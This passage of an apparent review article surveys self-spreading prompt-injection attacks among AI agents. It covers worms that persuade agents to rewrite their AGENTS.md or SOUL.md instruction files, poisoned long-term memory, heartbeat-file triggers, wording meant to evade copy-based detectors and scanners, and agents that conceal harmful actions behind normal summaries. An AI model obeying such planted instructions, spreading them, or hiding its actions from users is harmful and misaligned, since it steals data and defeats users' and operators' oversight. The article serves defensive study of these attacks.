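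Papadopoulos and colleagues see this as evidence that selection can make an attack more infectious. The evidence is thin, because each version has only 50 meetings and the best of several may owe part of its lead to luck. But the 20-hop runs show that an attack can lose much of its original wording and still spread. The chain discarded any version that stopped spreading, whatever its wording.

### When agents keep the goal but stop spreading it

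*Share-Borne AI Virus* found that the attacker's goal often outlasts the instruction to spread it, the opposite of what happened to the ideologies. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants took up the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to pass it on. The two findings are compatible because *Share-Borne AI Virus* counted every assistant that kept the goal, including those that could no longer spread it. In the chain, such agents would have dropped out before the next hop.

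The researchers also tested the attack without the outside service, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attack fully infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second hop in 30% and a third in 12%. After correcting for runs that ended while the attack was still spreading, the researchers estimated that it had a 73% chance of continuing at each hop.

Infected assistants often left the attack out of the files they wrote, which was a bigger obstacle to spreading than rewording. They omitted it from 32% of files at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, although the later figures rest on few files. Of the files that did carry the attack, 72–80% contained the spreading instruction word for word. Infected agents in the chain of paired meetings also sometimes failed to bring the attack up.

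A perfect copy in every file would not solve this, because each assistant must still decide to use it. With the outside service, the estimated chance of continuing at each hop was 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 93% for GPT-OSS-120B, 84% for Kimi-K2.6 and 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures count every assistant that took up the goal, while the 73% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash counts only those that could also spread it, so they are not directly comparable. About half of the remaining GPT-5.6 Luna chains died out every two hops, even though the service supplied a clean copy whenever an assistant used it.

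### Reposts that no longer infect anyone

Retelling worked worst in a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and comment, and tried to spread action attacks through it. An agent read an infected post and could save its content. The software then wiped the agent's context. When the agent later returned to the site, it could write its own post, which became the source of infection for the next agent.

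Some posts infected a first agent, but no attack infected a second one, even when the payload was a harmless line about being part of the agent network. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts competed for their attention. Infected agents also tended not to copy the text that had infected them. In one example, the original post gave new members three simple steps. The infected agent wrote a long reflection on identity and impermanence, in the style of other posts on the site, and mentioned the steps only in passing.

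The researchers had some success only when they stopped relying on the agent to copy the text. They changed the install script so that running it replaced the agent's SOUL.md with a complete copy of the attack. The attack then passed from one agent to the next about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, but it did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested only one hop, but they expect the attack could continue because each newly infected agent would start with the same file as the first.

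## How visible is a spreading attack, and what gives it away?

Stealth, or how hard an attack is to notice, depends on who is looking. The user usually sees only the final output, while the agents read the messages that carry the attack. An automatic detector may read those messages too, but it checks only for the features its developers chose.

| Attack | What the user sees | What the receiving agent reads | What a detector could look for |
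| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris II | A draft email with the attack text and a list of private details in it | An email with open instructions | A draft that repeats a stored email |
| Prompt Infection | An ordinary answer, perhaps with a malicious link | The full attack text | The same long passage in one message after another |
| CORBA | No useful answer | A message that looks harmless | Agents repeating the same output |
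| A false bank account | A payment that looks normal | A plausible fact | A mismatch with a trusted record |

### What users and agents notice

Users can easily spot the Morris II worm. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who checks a draft can see the stolen details in it, even if the attacker has hidden the instructions. The worm therefore depends on drafts being sent unread.

Users have less evidence of an attack when an agent can act, because its actions show up in the reply only if it mentions them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read, then gave the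 user a normal-looking summary of the inbox.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably do worse, because the participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Many agents keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complex for most users to check.

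An agent can read text that its user never sees. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) confirmed 15,387 prompt injections in web pages and server responses, about 87% of them invisible to human visitors. The researchers then asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of these injections. The closed models, such as GPT, obeyed the injection in only 0.6% of trials, but pointed it out in just 25.1%. In most of the other trials they ignored it without comment, so the user did not learn that the page was hostile.

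Models that do fall for a manipulation rarely mention it either. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) planted an invented concept in material that agents used to rank products and rental listings. Most models almost never mentioned manipulation in their reasoning, although they could recognise the concept as fake when asked directly. Only Claude Opus 4.8 flagged it consistently, and it did so in just 6–10% of cases when the text came from a search tool. A model may notice something without writing it down, but a person or another agent can act only on what it writes. A separate check that asks about manipulation directly might therefore catch more, though it would require another call to a model.

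### Detectors that look for commands

Many automatic detectors look for text that resembles an injected command, so they work poorly when the attack looks like office mail. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two such detectors from Meta on 8,400 emails. The emails came in pairs that differed in one clause. In one version, that clause claimed that the assistant had permission to act.

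The test scored each detector on how well it ranked the emails. A detector that always rates the suspicious email as more dangerous than the neutral one scores 1, and guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. Better training might help, but the text alone can't show whether the claim of permission is true.

A detector that watches one agent at a time can also miss a change that affects the whole group. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of support agents that begin to refer slightly more cases to senior staff. The rise is 1.3 standard deviations above normal, below the alarm threshold of 2. If referrals from four groups of agents all rise by that much, and the groups' usual fluctuations are independent, the combined referrals are 2.6 standard deviations above normal. A detector that tracked the total would raise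 an alarm.

### The Virtual Donkey

Cohen and colleagues built a detector for Morris II, called the Virtual Donkey, that looks only for copying, regardless of what the text says. A self-copying prompt has to appear in both the model's input and its output, so a draft that closely resembles one of the emails in the context is suspicious.

1. The assistant writes a draft as usual. The detector compares it with each email that the model received.
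2. It scores each comparison in three ways. BLEU counts short sequences of words that appear in both texts. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both, even with other words in between. METEOR matches individual words and allows for some variation, such as different endings.
3. It keeps the highest score on each measure and combines the three into a probability p that the draft contains a worm.
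4. If p reaches a chosen threshold, the detector warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft.

The formula for the probability is

p = σ(b + w₁·BLEU + w₂·ROUGE-L + w₃·METEOR),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant b and the weights w come from training on labelled examples. The calculation is quick and needs no extra call to a language model.

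For the main test, Cohen and colleagues generated 10,000 replies from the mailboxes of 100 Enron employees, half of them with the worm in the context. They trained the detector on 70% of the replies and tested it on the rest. With the threshold set to catch every worm, the detector caught 100% of the attacks and flagged 1.5% of the harmless replies.

Matsuoka cautions that these rates apply to the emails in that test. All the worms in the test used the same attack text, so Cohen and colleagues also tried the detector on other payloads, 20 other jailbreaks, and Hillary Clinton's emails.

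| Test | Worms caught at the default threshold | False alarms at the default threshold | False alarms if the threshold must catch every worm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original worm, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload: cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Payload: shop advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| New jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
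| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the default threshold, the detector performed well under most of these changes. It did worst on the Clinton emails, which suggests that it needs adjusting to the mail it will protect. The last column shows that catching every worm can cause many false alarms. In the advertising test, the detector missed only one or two of 1,500 worms, but catching those too would have meant flagging most harmless drafts. Cohen and colleagues labelled a draft as a worm whenever the attack was in the context, so some of the missed drafts may not have copied it.

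Cohen and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get past the detector, and they say it makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

### Why most alarms would be false

A false-positive rate of 1.5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the assistants at a large company write a million messages, and 100 of them carry the worm. A detector with the rates from the main test catches all 100. It also flags 1.5% of the 999,900 harmless messages, or about 15,000. The chance that an alarm is real is

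100 / (100 + 999,900 × 0.015) ≈ 0.66%.

About one alarm in 150 is real. In Cohen and colleagues' test, half of the drafts came from runs with the worm, so the same rates would make about 98.5% of alarms real.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer security. In Axelsson's example, a small network produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that catches every break-in must flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless entries for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson argued that a security officer who gets mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore all alarms.

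In the company's case, half the detector's alarms would be real only if it flagged no more than about one harmless message in 10,000. The Virtual Donkey's rate is 150 times higher. At that rate, an employee who sends 40 emails a day would get about three false alarms in a working week, and might click through a real alarm out of habit.

Attacks may be even rarer than in this example. Khodayari and colleagues found prompt injections on 9,676 pages in a collection of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight per million. The rate is a rough guide at best, because web pages differ from email and few of these injections were self-spreading. The researchers also searched for known phrases, so they would have missed attacks written in ordinary language.

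Alarms are more useful when someone compares them. If 100 messages from different mailboxes contain the same unusual passage, they stand out even among 15,000 false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of the injections they found to 54 templates, so grouping similar texts can greatly reduce the work. Newsletters and legal notices also repeat, but a company can learn to recognise those.

### Copying without spreading, and spreading without copying

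A detector of copied text can also go wrong because a message's resemblance to an attack doesn't show whether the message spreads it. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a public version of the Virtual Donkey on chains of three email agents. A planted text told each agent to do a small sum with a support ticket's number and to pass the procedure on. Each agent got a new ticket number, so it could not succeed by copying an earlier answer. Xiao counted the first agent's email as spreading the attack if both later agents did the sum correctly.

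With agents running GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 versions of the text spread. The detector missed eight of those 19 at its default threshold. It gave one of the missed emails a 1.3% probability of being an attack, yet both later agents carried out the instruction.

Xiao also gave the agents 192 legitimate tasks, and the detector flagged 70 of the replies (36%). It flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgements and few of the paraphrases. Almost all the false alarms came when the user had asked the agent to quote a message or reuse a template, and the detector flagged every reply that did this correctly. Half of the tasks asked for such copying, so the 36% rate does not apply to ordinary mail. But an office that relies on standard replies could have a false-positive rate far above the original 1.5%.

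Changing the threshold did not fix this. Xiao raised it until the detector flagged none of a separate set of 192 legitimate replies. On the test tasks, which used new templates, the detector still flagged 15 legitimate replies and caught only one of the 19 spreading emails. With GPT-6.1 Sol, none of the attacks spread, but the detector flagged 98 of 192 legitimate replies at the default threshold, so a company using that model would have had only false alarms.

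Any detector that sees only the text is bound to make some mistakes. The same contact details may be fine to send to one person and forbidden to send to another. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases in which the text was identical but the company's policy differed. Such a detector must give the same answer to both, so it gets one case in each pair wrong.

### Exact copies leave a pattern, and paraphrases drift

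Exact copying preserves an attack but leaves the same passage everywhere it spreads, which a detector of copied text can find. If agents reword the passage, that repetition disappears, but the content can drift, as the ideologies did in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains. Attacks that evade such detectors therefore tend to be copied less faithfully.

Xiao's results show that an attack can escape detection and still work over short distances. Eight emails kept a working instruction without enough resemblance to set off the detector. But Xiao followed each one through only two more agents, and the procedure was short. A longer attack would have more details that could be lost each time an agent reworded it.

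Some details must stay the same however the message is reworded, such as the address where stolen records are sent or a fraudster's bank account number. A defender can look for these details even when the surrounding sentences vary, although a false account number looks like a real one until someone checks it.

A reworded attack may still have a recognisable style. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that many of their attack texts used similar language whatever their message was. The texts often mentioned consciousness and persistence, included science-fiction role play and used words such as "resonance", "echoes" and "mirrors". The researchers call this style a "viral persona". It arose during automated selection, but attacks can spread without it, and a filter for these words would also flag harmless conversations. The style is more useful as a reason to look closer, for example when a coding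 agent's notes suddenly mention consciousness.

### A bias that no message mentions

The trade-off depends on the attack's content being in the messages. Weckbecker and colleagues tested a case in which it is not. Language models sometimes associate a number with an unrelated idea, so a model told to love a certain three-digit number may also become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers gave such a number to the first of six agents in a chain and told that agent to share its enthusiasm. Each agent talked only to its neighbours, and afterwards the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal.

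The researchers discarded conversations that mentioned the animal's name, which were fewer than 1% of the total. The table shows how many times more often agents named the animal than after similar conversations about random numbers. The figures are averages over ten numbers linked to each animal, and the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Position in the chain | Lion, average | Lion, strongest number |
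| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20.2× | 65.6× |
| Second | 6.3× | 24.7× |
| Third | 5.0× | 23.9× |
| Fourth | 3.3× | 7.5× |
| Fifth | 2.0× | 5.5× |
| Sixth | 2.1× | 6.3× |

The effect was weaker for penguins, falling from an average of 3.4× for the first agent to 1.0×, or no difference, for the sixth. Of the ten animals tested, six still showed a statistically significant effect at the fourth agent and three at the sixth. The averages are a fairer measure than the strongest result, which is the highest of ten and may be partly due to luck.

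The effect on truthfulness was small. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less so, using a quiz about common misconceptions. The average gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Discussing numbers of either kind had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 78.7% to between 70% and 75%. The paper's original title used the phrase "viral misalignment", while the later conference version refers to "subliminal biases", which fits these results better.

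No message in this kind of attack mentions the animal, so Weckbecker and colleagues argue that it escapes both detectors and paraphrasing. But the number is visible, and a monitor could notice that agents oddly keep praising it, even without knowing what it does. The attack also still requires each agent to copy something exactly, though only three digits, and agents sometimes failed to mention the number.

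The link between a number and an idea also differs between models. In each chain, all the agents ran on the same small model from 2024, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. In a group that mixes models, an agent could pass the number to another agent whose model doesn't link it to the idea.

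## What lets an attack outlast the conversation that delivered it?

To outlast its conversation, an attack needs a copy in a place that some agent will read later. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Mingming Zha and XiaoFeng Wang describe this as a sequence of three events:

W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃).

An attack can outlast the conversation that delivered it when an agent writes text influenced by the attacker to a file or memory. Later, that text enters a model's context again, and the model then takes a risky action because of it, such as sending data out or passing the attack on. These events may be days apart, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss the connection between them.

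### Where the text can stay

Storage places differ most in the second event. The table orders them from the least to the most certain to bring the text back.

| Place | When an agent reads the text again | What tends to stop the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current context | At every step, but only until the conversation ends | The conversation ends |
| Searchable memory | When a search for a later task returns it | Other memories match the task better |
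| Ordinary files | When the agent opens the file | The agent has no reason to open it |
| Shared documents and repositories | When any agent working with them opens them | Someone edits or replaces the text |
| Instruction files | At every start, without anyone choosing to | Someone restores the file |

The top and bottom of this ranking are firm, but the middle three can change places. For example, a search of a nearly empty memory returns almost everything in it. Shared files rank above private ones because more agents may open them. Shared files carried the attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* between assistants, and code repositories carried AgentHopper, a demonstration attack on coding agents.

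A file's name is a poor guide to how much influence it has over an agent. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md at every start, so an attacker can use it like an instruction file. In the chain of paired meetings that Papadopoulos and colleagues built, a file of the same name reached the model only if the agent opened it.

### Searchable memory fills up

An attack on searchable memory fails if the memory system doesn't store the attacker's text, a later search doesn't return it, or the agent reads it but doesn't act on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures these three points of failure separately.

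In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted instructions through these stages in five open-source memory systems. An agent running GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a series of tasks, such as handling email or payments, and started each one with an empty context except for whatever its memory system retrieved. The researchers added one malicious instruction to a single tool result, usually during the first task, and did not intervene again.

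Attacks rarely failed at storage, since four of the systems kept some form of the instruction in at least 98% of runs. The exception, Mem0, extracts facts from each session and kept the instruction in 61%. When the memory started empty and all the tasks were of one kind, searches returned the instruction in 33% to 90% of later tasks, depending on the system. The agent followed it in only about a quarter of those tasks, and in 14% with Mem0.

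Yang and colleagues then mixed different kinds of task and filled the memory beforehand with about 50 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Later tasks where the search returned the instruction | Later tasks where the agent followed it | Runs where the agent followed it at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memora | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| A-MEM | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Mem0 | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
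| Letta | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Graphiti | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Every system returned the instruction less often with the earlier conversations than in the same mixed tasks without them. Letta's rate fell most, from 56% to 8%. Letta has a small core memory that it supplies in every session, much like an instruction file. Without the earlier history, it still returned the instruction more than half the time after 30 tasks, while retrieval from most of the other systems declined. With the history, the instruction probably seldom got into the core memory, and the agent never followed it. An attacker gains a lot from placing text in memory that the agent always reads, but has to get it stored there first.

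A memory system can also multiply the attack. If the agent retrieves the instruction and acts on it, the system may save a record of that action, including the instruction. These copies may remain after the attacker's original entry is gone. In A-MEM, about 40% of the searches that found the attack returned at least one such copy. That share rose to 63% when the researchers optimised the wording for the memory system.

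Yang and colleagues tested one planted instruction per run, but a persistent attacker could plant more. Success rates also depend heavily on the test. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 50% for memory attacks on two agents, and that agents retrieve long-term memories without verifying where they came from.

### Files that an agent must open

In the paired meetings, infected agents that had saved the attack outside SOUL.md passed it on about a third as often as those that had saved it in that file. Papadopoulos and colleagues also recorded which agent was responsible when a meeting failed.

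| Where the infected agent kept the attack | Share of infected agents | Attack passed on | Infected agent failed to spread it | Clean agent did not take it up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap arose before the attack reached the clean agent. Agents whose system prompts didn't contain the attack often missed or dismissed the instructions in their other files, so they never raised the subject with the clean agent. When they did try to spread the attack, they succeeded a little over half the time.

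The agents chose where to save the text, so the comparison isn't controlled. An agent that put the attack in a side file may have been less convinced by it, and would then have spread it less wherever it was saved. The second row also covers far fewer agents. Still, the explanation fits how the software works, because an agent is less likely to overlook a file in its system prompt than one it has to open.

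### ClawWorm: an attack that edits the instruction file

*AgentWorm*, first released in March 2026 as ClawWorm, directly targets the instruction files of OpenClaw agents that share a group chat.

1. An infected agent persuades another agent to change its own AGENTS.md file. It does this by sharing a web page, recommending a skill or sending the text directly.
2. The change has two parts. One adds the payload to the agent's startup routine, and the other is a standing rule to pass the attack on during ordinary conversation.
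3. OpenClaw loads the file into the system prompt at the next start, and the agent carries out the payload.
4. The agent follows the standing rule in the group chat, and the cycle begins again with whoever reads its message.

The researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated network. They combined the three routes with three payloads: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching new orders from the attacker's website. They tested each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation.

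| Model | Attack written to AGENTS.md | Payload ran after a restart | Agent passed the attack on | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Overall, 63% of trials succeeded at all three stages. The success rate was highest for skills, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. The first two columns show how persistence helps the attacker. Models that accepted the change nearly always acted on it later, except Kimi-K2.5, which often refused to run the commands it had saved.

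Repeated attempts also made the attack more likely to succeed. It worked against DeepSeek-V3.2 on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. Outlasting a single conversation therefore also helps an attack because an infected agent that stays in a group chat can keep trying.

In a separate test, the researchers restarted infected agents five times. The text was still in AGENTS.md after the fifth restart in all 90 trials, and the payload ran after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. No agent removed the text on its own. But when Papadopoulos and colleagues put an attack in the SOUL.md of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent deleted it and warned its partner.

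The main trials counted an attack as passed on if the infected agent included it in a reply, whether or not another agent adopted it. A set of 90 chains, each allowed up to five hops, gives better evidence of actual spread. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Skills and web pages deliver a stored copy each time, so the five-hop limit cut some chains short. In direct messages, the models gradually weakened the wording, for instance by turning a coordinator's order into a colleague's suggestion.

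Real group chats would probably slow the attack down, because they contain other messages and include people who might notice one agent asking another to edit its configuration.

### What happens when the software stops reloading the text

The mitigations tested in *AgentWorm* also show which parts of the attack depend on storage. The tests used four of the five models, on which the attack succeeded 65% of the time without a defence. Warnings written in the agents' own files lowered this to 55%, 53% or 37%, depending on how specific the warnings were. Some agents read both the warning and the attack in the same file and followed the attack, which had more concrete steps.

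Blocking shell commands stopped all three payloads, but agents still saved the attack in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. The researchers call such agents asymptomatic carriers. A sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a disposable container, stopped everything, because changes to AGENTS.md were deleted with the container. The sandbox would also discard useful changes to that file. The researchers recommend turning the sandbox on by default, handling chat messages separately from trusted instructions, and reviewing skills before publication. None of the 14 active deployments whose settings they found on GitHub used the sandbox.

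Hermes Agent, a similar product from Nous Research, loads less text automatically. At startup it loads only a short description of each skill, and the agent must open the skill to see the rest. The original attack failed there, so the researchers rewrote it to get past a security scanner and to stay inactive inside a skill until a conversation called for that skill. With Minimax-M2.5, the payload ran in 67% of trials, compared with 94% for the skill route on OpenClaw. The attack as a whole succeeded in 57%, down from 91%. The scanner and the new wording, rather than the reduced loading, may explain some of that drop.

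### Files that an agent reads on a timer

An instruction file takes effect when a session starts, and often a person has to start it. Some agents also have a "heartbeat" file, a list of pending work that the software gives the model at regular intervals, so an attack in that file doesn't need a person to trigger it.

Zha and Wang wrote a program that traces through an agent framework's source code to find places where stored text can reach the model. It found 31 in three open-source frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. The frameworks loaded text from 26 of these places into the user prompt, where the user's request normally goes, and from the other five into the system prompt.

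In all three frameworks, one chat message started an attack that reached three agents in a row without human help. The message led an agent to save the attack in its scheduled task file. At the next heartbeat, the agent read the file and posted to a shared channel, where another agent picked up the attack. A three-hop chain also crossed from one framework to another. In other tests, an agent limited to files and messages got a more powerful agent to carry out the attacker's commands, and an infected agent sent out its own system prompt and workspace files.

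Zha and Wang found that agents obeyed text in the user prompt more often than text in the system prompt. They suggest that models treat the user prompt as a direct request, and that text closer to the model's reply has more influence. If so, the text an agent reads most reliably isn't always the text it is most likely to obey. A heartbeat file could be more dangerous than SOUL.md, even though both load automatically.

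The size of this effect is unknown, because the paper describes compliance only as "high" or "lower". It also reports 100% success for both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the number of trials. Developers have since released newer models, so the study is good evidence that these storage places exist and can carry an attack, but weak evidence of how often one would succeed today.

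In one of Zha and Wang's tests, an infected agent stayed infected but couldn't spread the attack when it lost permission to send messages, and could spread the attack but not keep it when it lost permission to write files. Only removing both permissions stopped both, and it also stopped the agent from doing its normal work. Zha and Wang therefore propose that, until an agent can no longer take risky actions, software should refuse to load any file that untrusted text has influenced. They report that this rule, with several supporting controls, blocked every attack they had demonstrated on one framework.

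### Which files will an agent agree to change?

An agent has to save an attack before it can be loaded automatically. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a live OpenClaw agent connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and a real file system. They sent it plausible requests to record false information, such as an invented business habit. Across four models, the agent accepted 87.5–100% of changes to MEMORY.md, compared with 65–96% of changes to the files that describe its identity, its owner and its rules.

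Once the false text was in place, the two kinds of file led to harmful actions about equally often, in 60–89% and 61–93% of cases. The memory file is therefore the easier target in OpenClaw, and choosing it makes the attack little less effective. But the researchers made their requests directly in chat, and an attacker who can only send an email might succeed less often.

Ma, Lin and colleagues (*ZoneClaw*, 2026) tested that harder case. Their attacker controlled only material the agent might come across during legitimate work, such as an email, a forum post or a marketplace listing. A new session then began with the saved files but without the earlier conversation, and the user asked for something harmless. The attack affected that task in 372 of 480 trials (78%).

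Saved text can have less power than this. In a smaller test, Ma and colleagues put an unrequested writing rule in the agent's memory, and the agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks. When the user's request contradicted the rule, the agent never followed it. Their proposed system keeps outside claims in a separate memory, where they can't guide actions until another process checks them against trusted information. This reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6, although many of the attacker's claims remained in storage.

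A cruder solution is to discourage changes. Wang and colleagues told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before editing its memory and identity files. Malicious changes fell from 87% to 5% on average, but the agent made at most 13% of the legitimate changes it was asked for.

### What a blocking prompt, a false fact and a theft each need

A blocking prompt works only while its loop continues. CORBA's loop runs on messages in the current context, so ending the conversation and clearing the history should stop it. The attack also can't easily save itself, because an agent that only repeats a useless reply isn't writing to files. An attacker who wants the blocking to last needs something that restarts it, such as a startup routine or a heartbeat file. *AgentWorm*'s resource-wasting payload used the startup routine, and 62% of its trials succeeded at all three stages.

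A false fact can sit in memory much longer before it does harm. The wrong bank account for the firm's supplier only has to be retrieved when someone pays that supplier, and a search about the supplier is likely to find it. The low retrieval rates that Yang and colleagues found in a full memory may therefore understate this danger, because they are averages over many unrelated tasks. Ju and colleagues' agents gave the false answer from stored chats almost as often as in the live conversation. In one of Ma and colleagues' scenarios, a forum post redirected an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a false source of information, and the agent used that source in the later task in all 30 trials.

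Theft may need only one successful run, because deleting the attack afterwards doesn't bring the data back. Persistence gives the thief more chances. If each later task has a probability q of triggering the theft, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in n tasks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 tasks is 64%. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect. With Memora's full memory, the agent followed the planted instruction in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs, which averaged about 22 tasks each. That 45% is lower than the formula gives, partly because runs differed in length and successes probably clustered in some of them.

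A stored instruction can also turn a one-time leak into a continuing one. In another of Ma and colleagues' scenarios, the agent saved a rule to send a hidden copy of certain emails to an extra address. The user's later email still went out as requested, so nothing appeared to have failed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hidden copy went to the attacker in 60% to 80% of trials.

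## Which kinds spread furthest, and what decides it?

How far an attack spreads depends on how long it lasts, how many agents it reaches in that time, and how often it infects them. The reproduction number, the average number of agents that each infected agent goes on to infect, combines all three.

### The threshold of one

The formula for the reproduction number is

R = c × p × D,

where c is the number of clean agents an infected agent contacts per day (or per turn, or any other unit of time), p is the chance that a contact infects one of them, and D is the number of days the agent stays infectious. Suppose an infected email assistant writes to ten clean assistants a day, infects 5% of them and spreads the attack for three days before someone cleans it. R is then 10 × 0.05 × 3 = 1.5. If someone cleaned it after one day, R would be 0.5.

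Starting from one infected agent, the average number of new infections at hop n is Rⁿ, which grows with each hop if R is above one and shrinks if R is below one. If R is 1.5, the average is about 58 new infections at the tenth hop. If R is 0.5, it is about 0.001, and the whole outbreak averages only two agents, including the first.

An attack can still do harm when R is below one, the threshold for an epidemic. The average outbreak then reaches 1/(1 − R) agents. For an R of 0.9 that is ten agents, and the firm has only three. A thief who needs to reach only one database agent can steal data without causing an epidemic. The threshold matters most for attacks meant to cross large networks.

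*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which examines AI trading systems, uses a simpler version, R = k × p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader both obeys the attack and passes it on. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k is one less than the number of agents. The paper calculates that an attack on such a forum would cross the threshold with more than ten agents, even against the most resistant model it considers.

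But the paper takes p from prompt injection tests, which measure whether a model obeys an attack, not whether it passes the attack on. The two rates can differ greatly, as they did for GPT-4o in Chang and colleagues' test of the email worm.

### A worked example

The paired meetings that Papadopoulos and colleagues set up give a better estimate of p, because they counted only agents whose files were likely to make them spread the attack again. Weighting the success rates of later agents by where they kept the attack, in SOUL.md (88%) or in other files (12%), gives an average chance per meeting of

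0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50.

If each infected agent meets two clean ones, R is about 1.01, almost exactly at the threshold. With three meetings, R is about 1.5, and one infected agent leads to an average of about 63 new infections at the tenth hop. Even with three meetings per agent, about a quarter of outbreaks would die out if the meetings are independent, because the first few infected agents would, by chance, infect no others.

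The experiment measured only p. The researchers fixed the number of meetings, and nobody cleaned an infected agent, so c and D remain unknown for real networks.

The 50% chance is also probably too high for a real population, because all the agents in a chain ran on the same model and the researchers had selected texts that worked on such agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these texts and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. If half the agents in a network were immune, the average chance would fall to 25%, and each infected agent would need about four meetings to keep the attack going.

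The agents also had nothing else to do, and the software connected them automatically. When the researchers gave agents coding tasks, the attack spread less, mostly because infected agents turned to their project files and didn't pass it on. Telling agents that they were on a social network also reduced infections, because they then trusted the messages less. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were easier to infect than those with the default text.

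### How uniform assumptions inflate the number

*AgentWorm* projects a reproduction number of 21 to 32 for its attack on OpenClaw agents. The projection assumes that each agent has five active contacts per round of interaction and that people clean 5% of infected agents per round, so an infected agent would stay infectious for about 20 rounds on average. The range reflects how the attack's success rate varies between models.

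R depends heavily on the assumed cleaning rate. The paper also considers a case in which people clean half of the infected agents each round, which would lower R to about 1.6 to 2.4 by the same formula.

The number of different agents an infected agent talks to matters just as much. If it talks to the same five every round, it can cause at most five infections, however long it stays infectious, unless some of those agents are cleaned and then reinfected. The success rates also include repeated attempts on the same agent, so a contact here means a long conversation.

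A mixed population can also make an attack look less dangerous than it is. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two classes of agents.

| Infected agent | New infections among networked agents | New infections among isolated agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Networked agents can write messages and shared files, while isolated agents mostly just read some of what the others produce. Someone who looked only at spread within each class would find 0.75 and 0.45, both safely below one. But the attack can also pass from a networked agent to an isolated one and back. The overall growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table, treated as a matrix:

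(1.20 + √0.97) / 2 ≈ 1.09.

Infections would therefore grow by about 9% per hop. A defender only needs to bring the combined factor below one, which doesn't require reducing every number to zero.

### A simulated town

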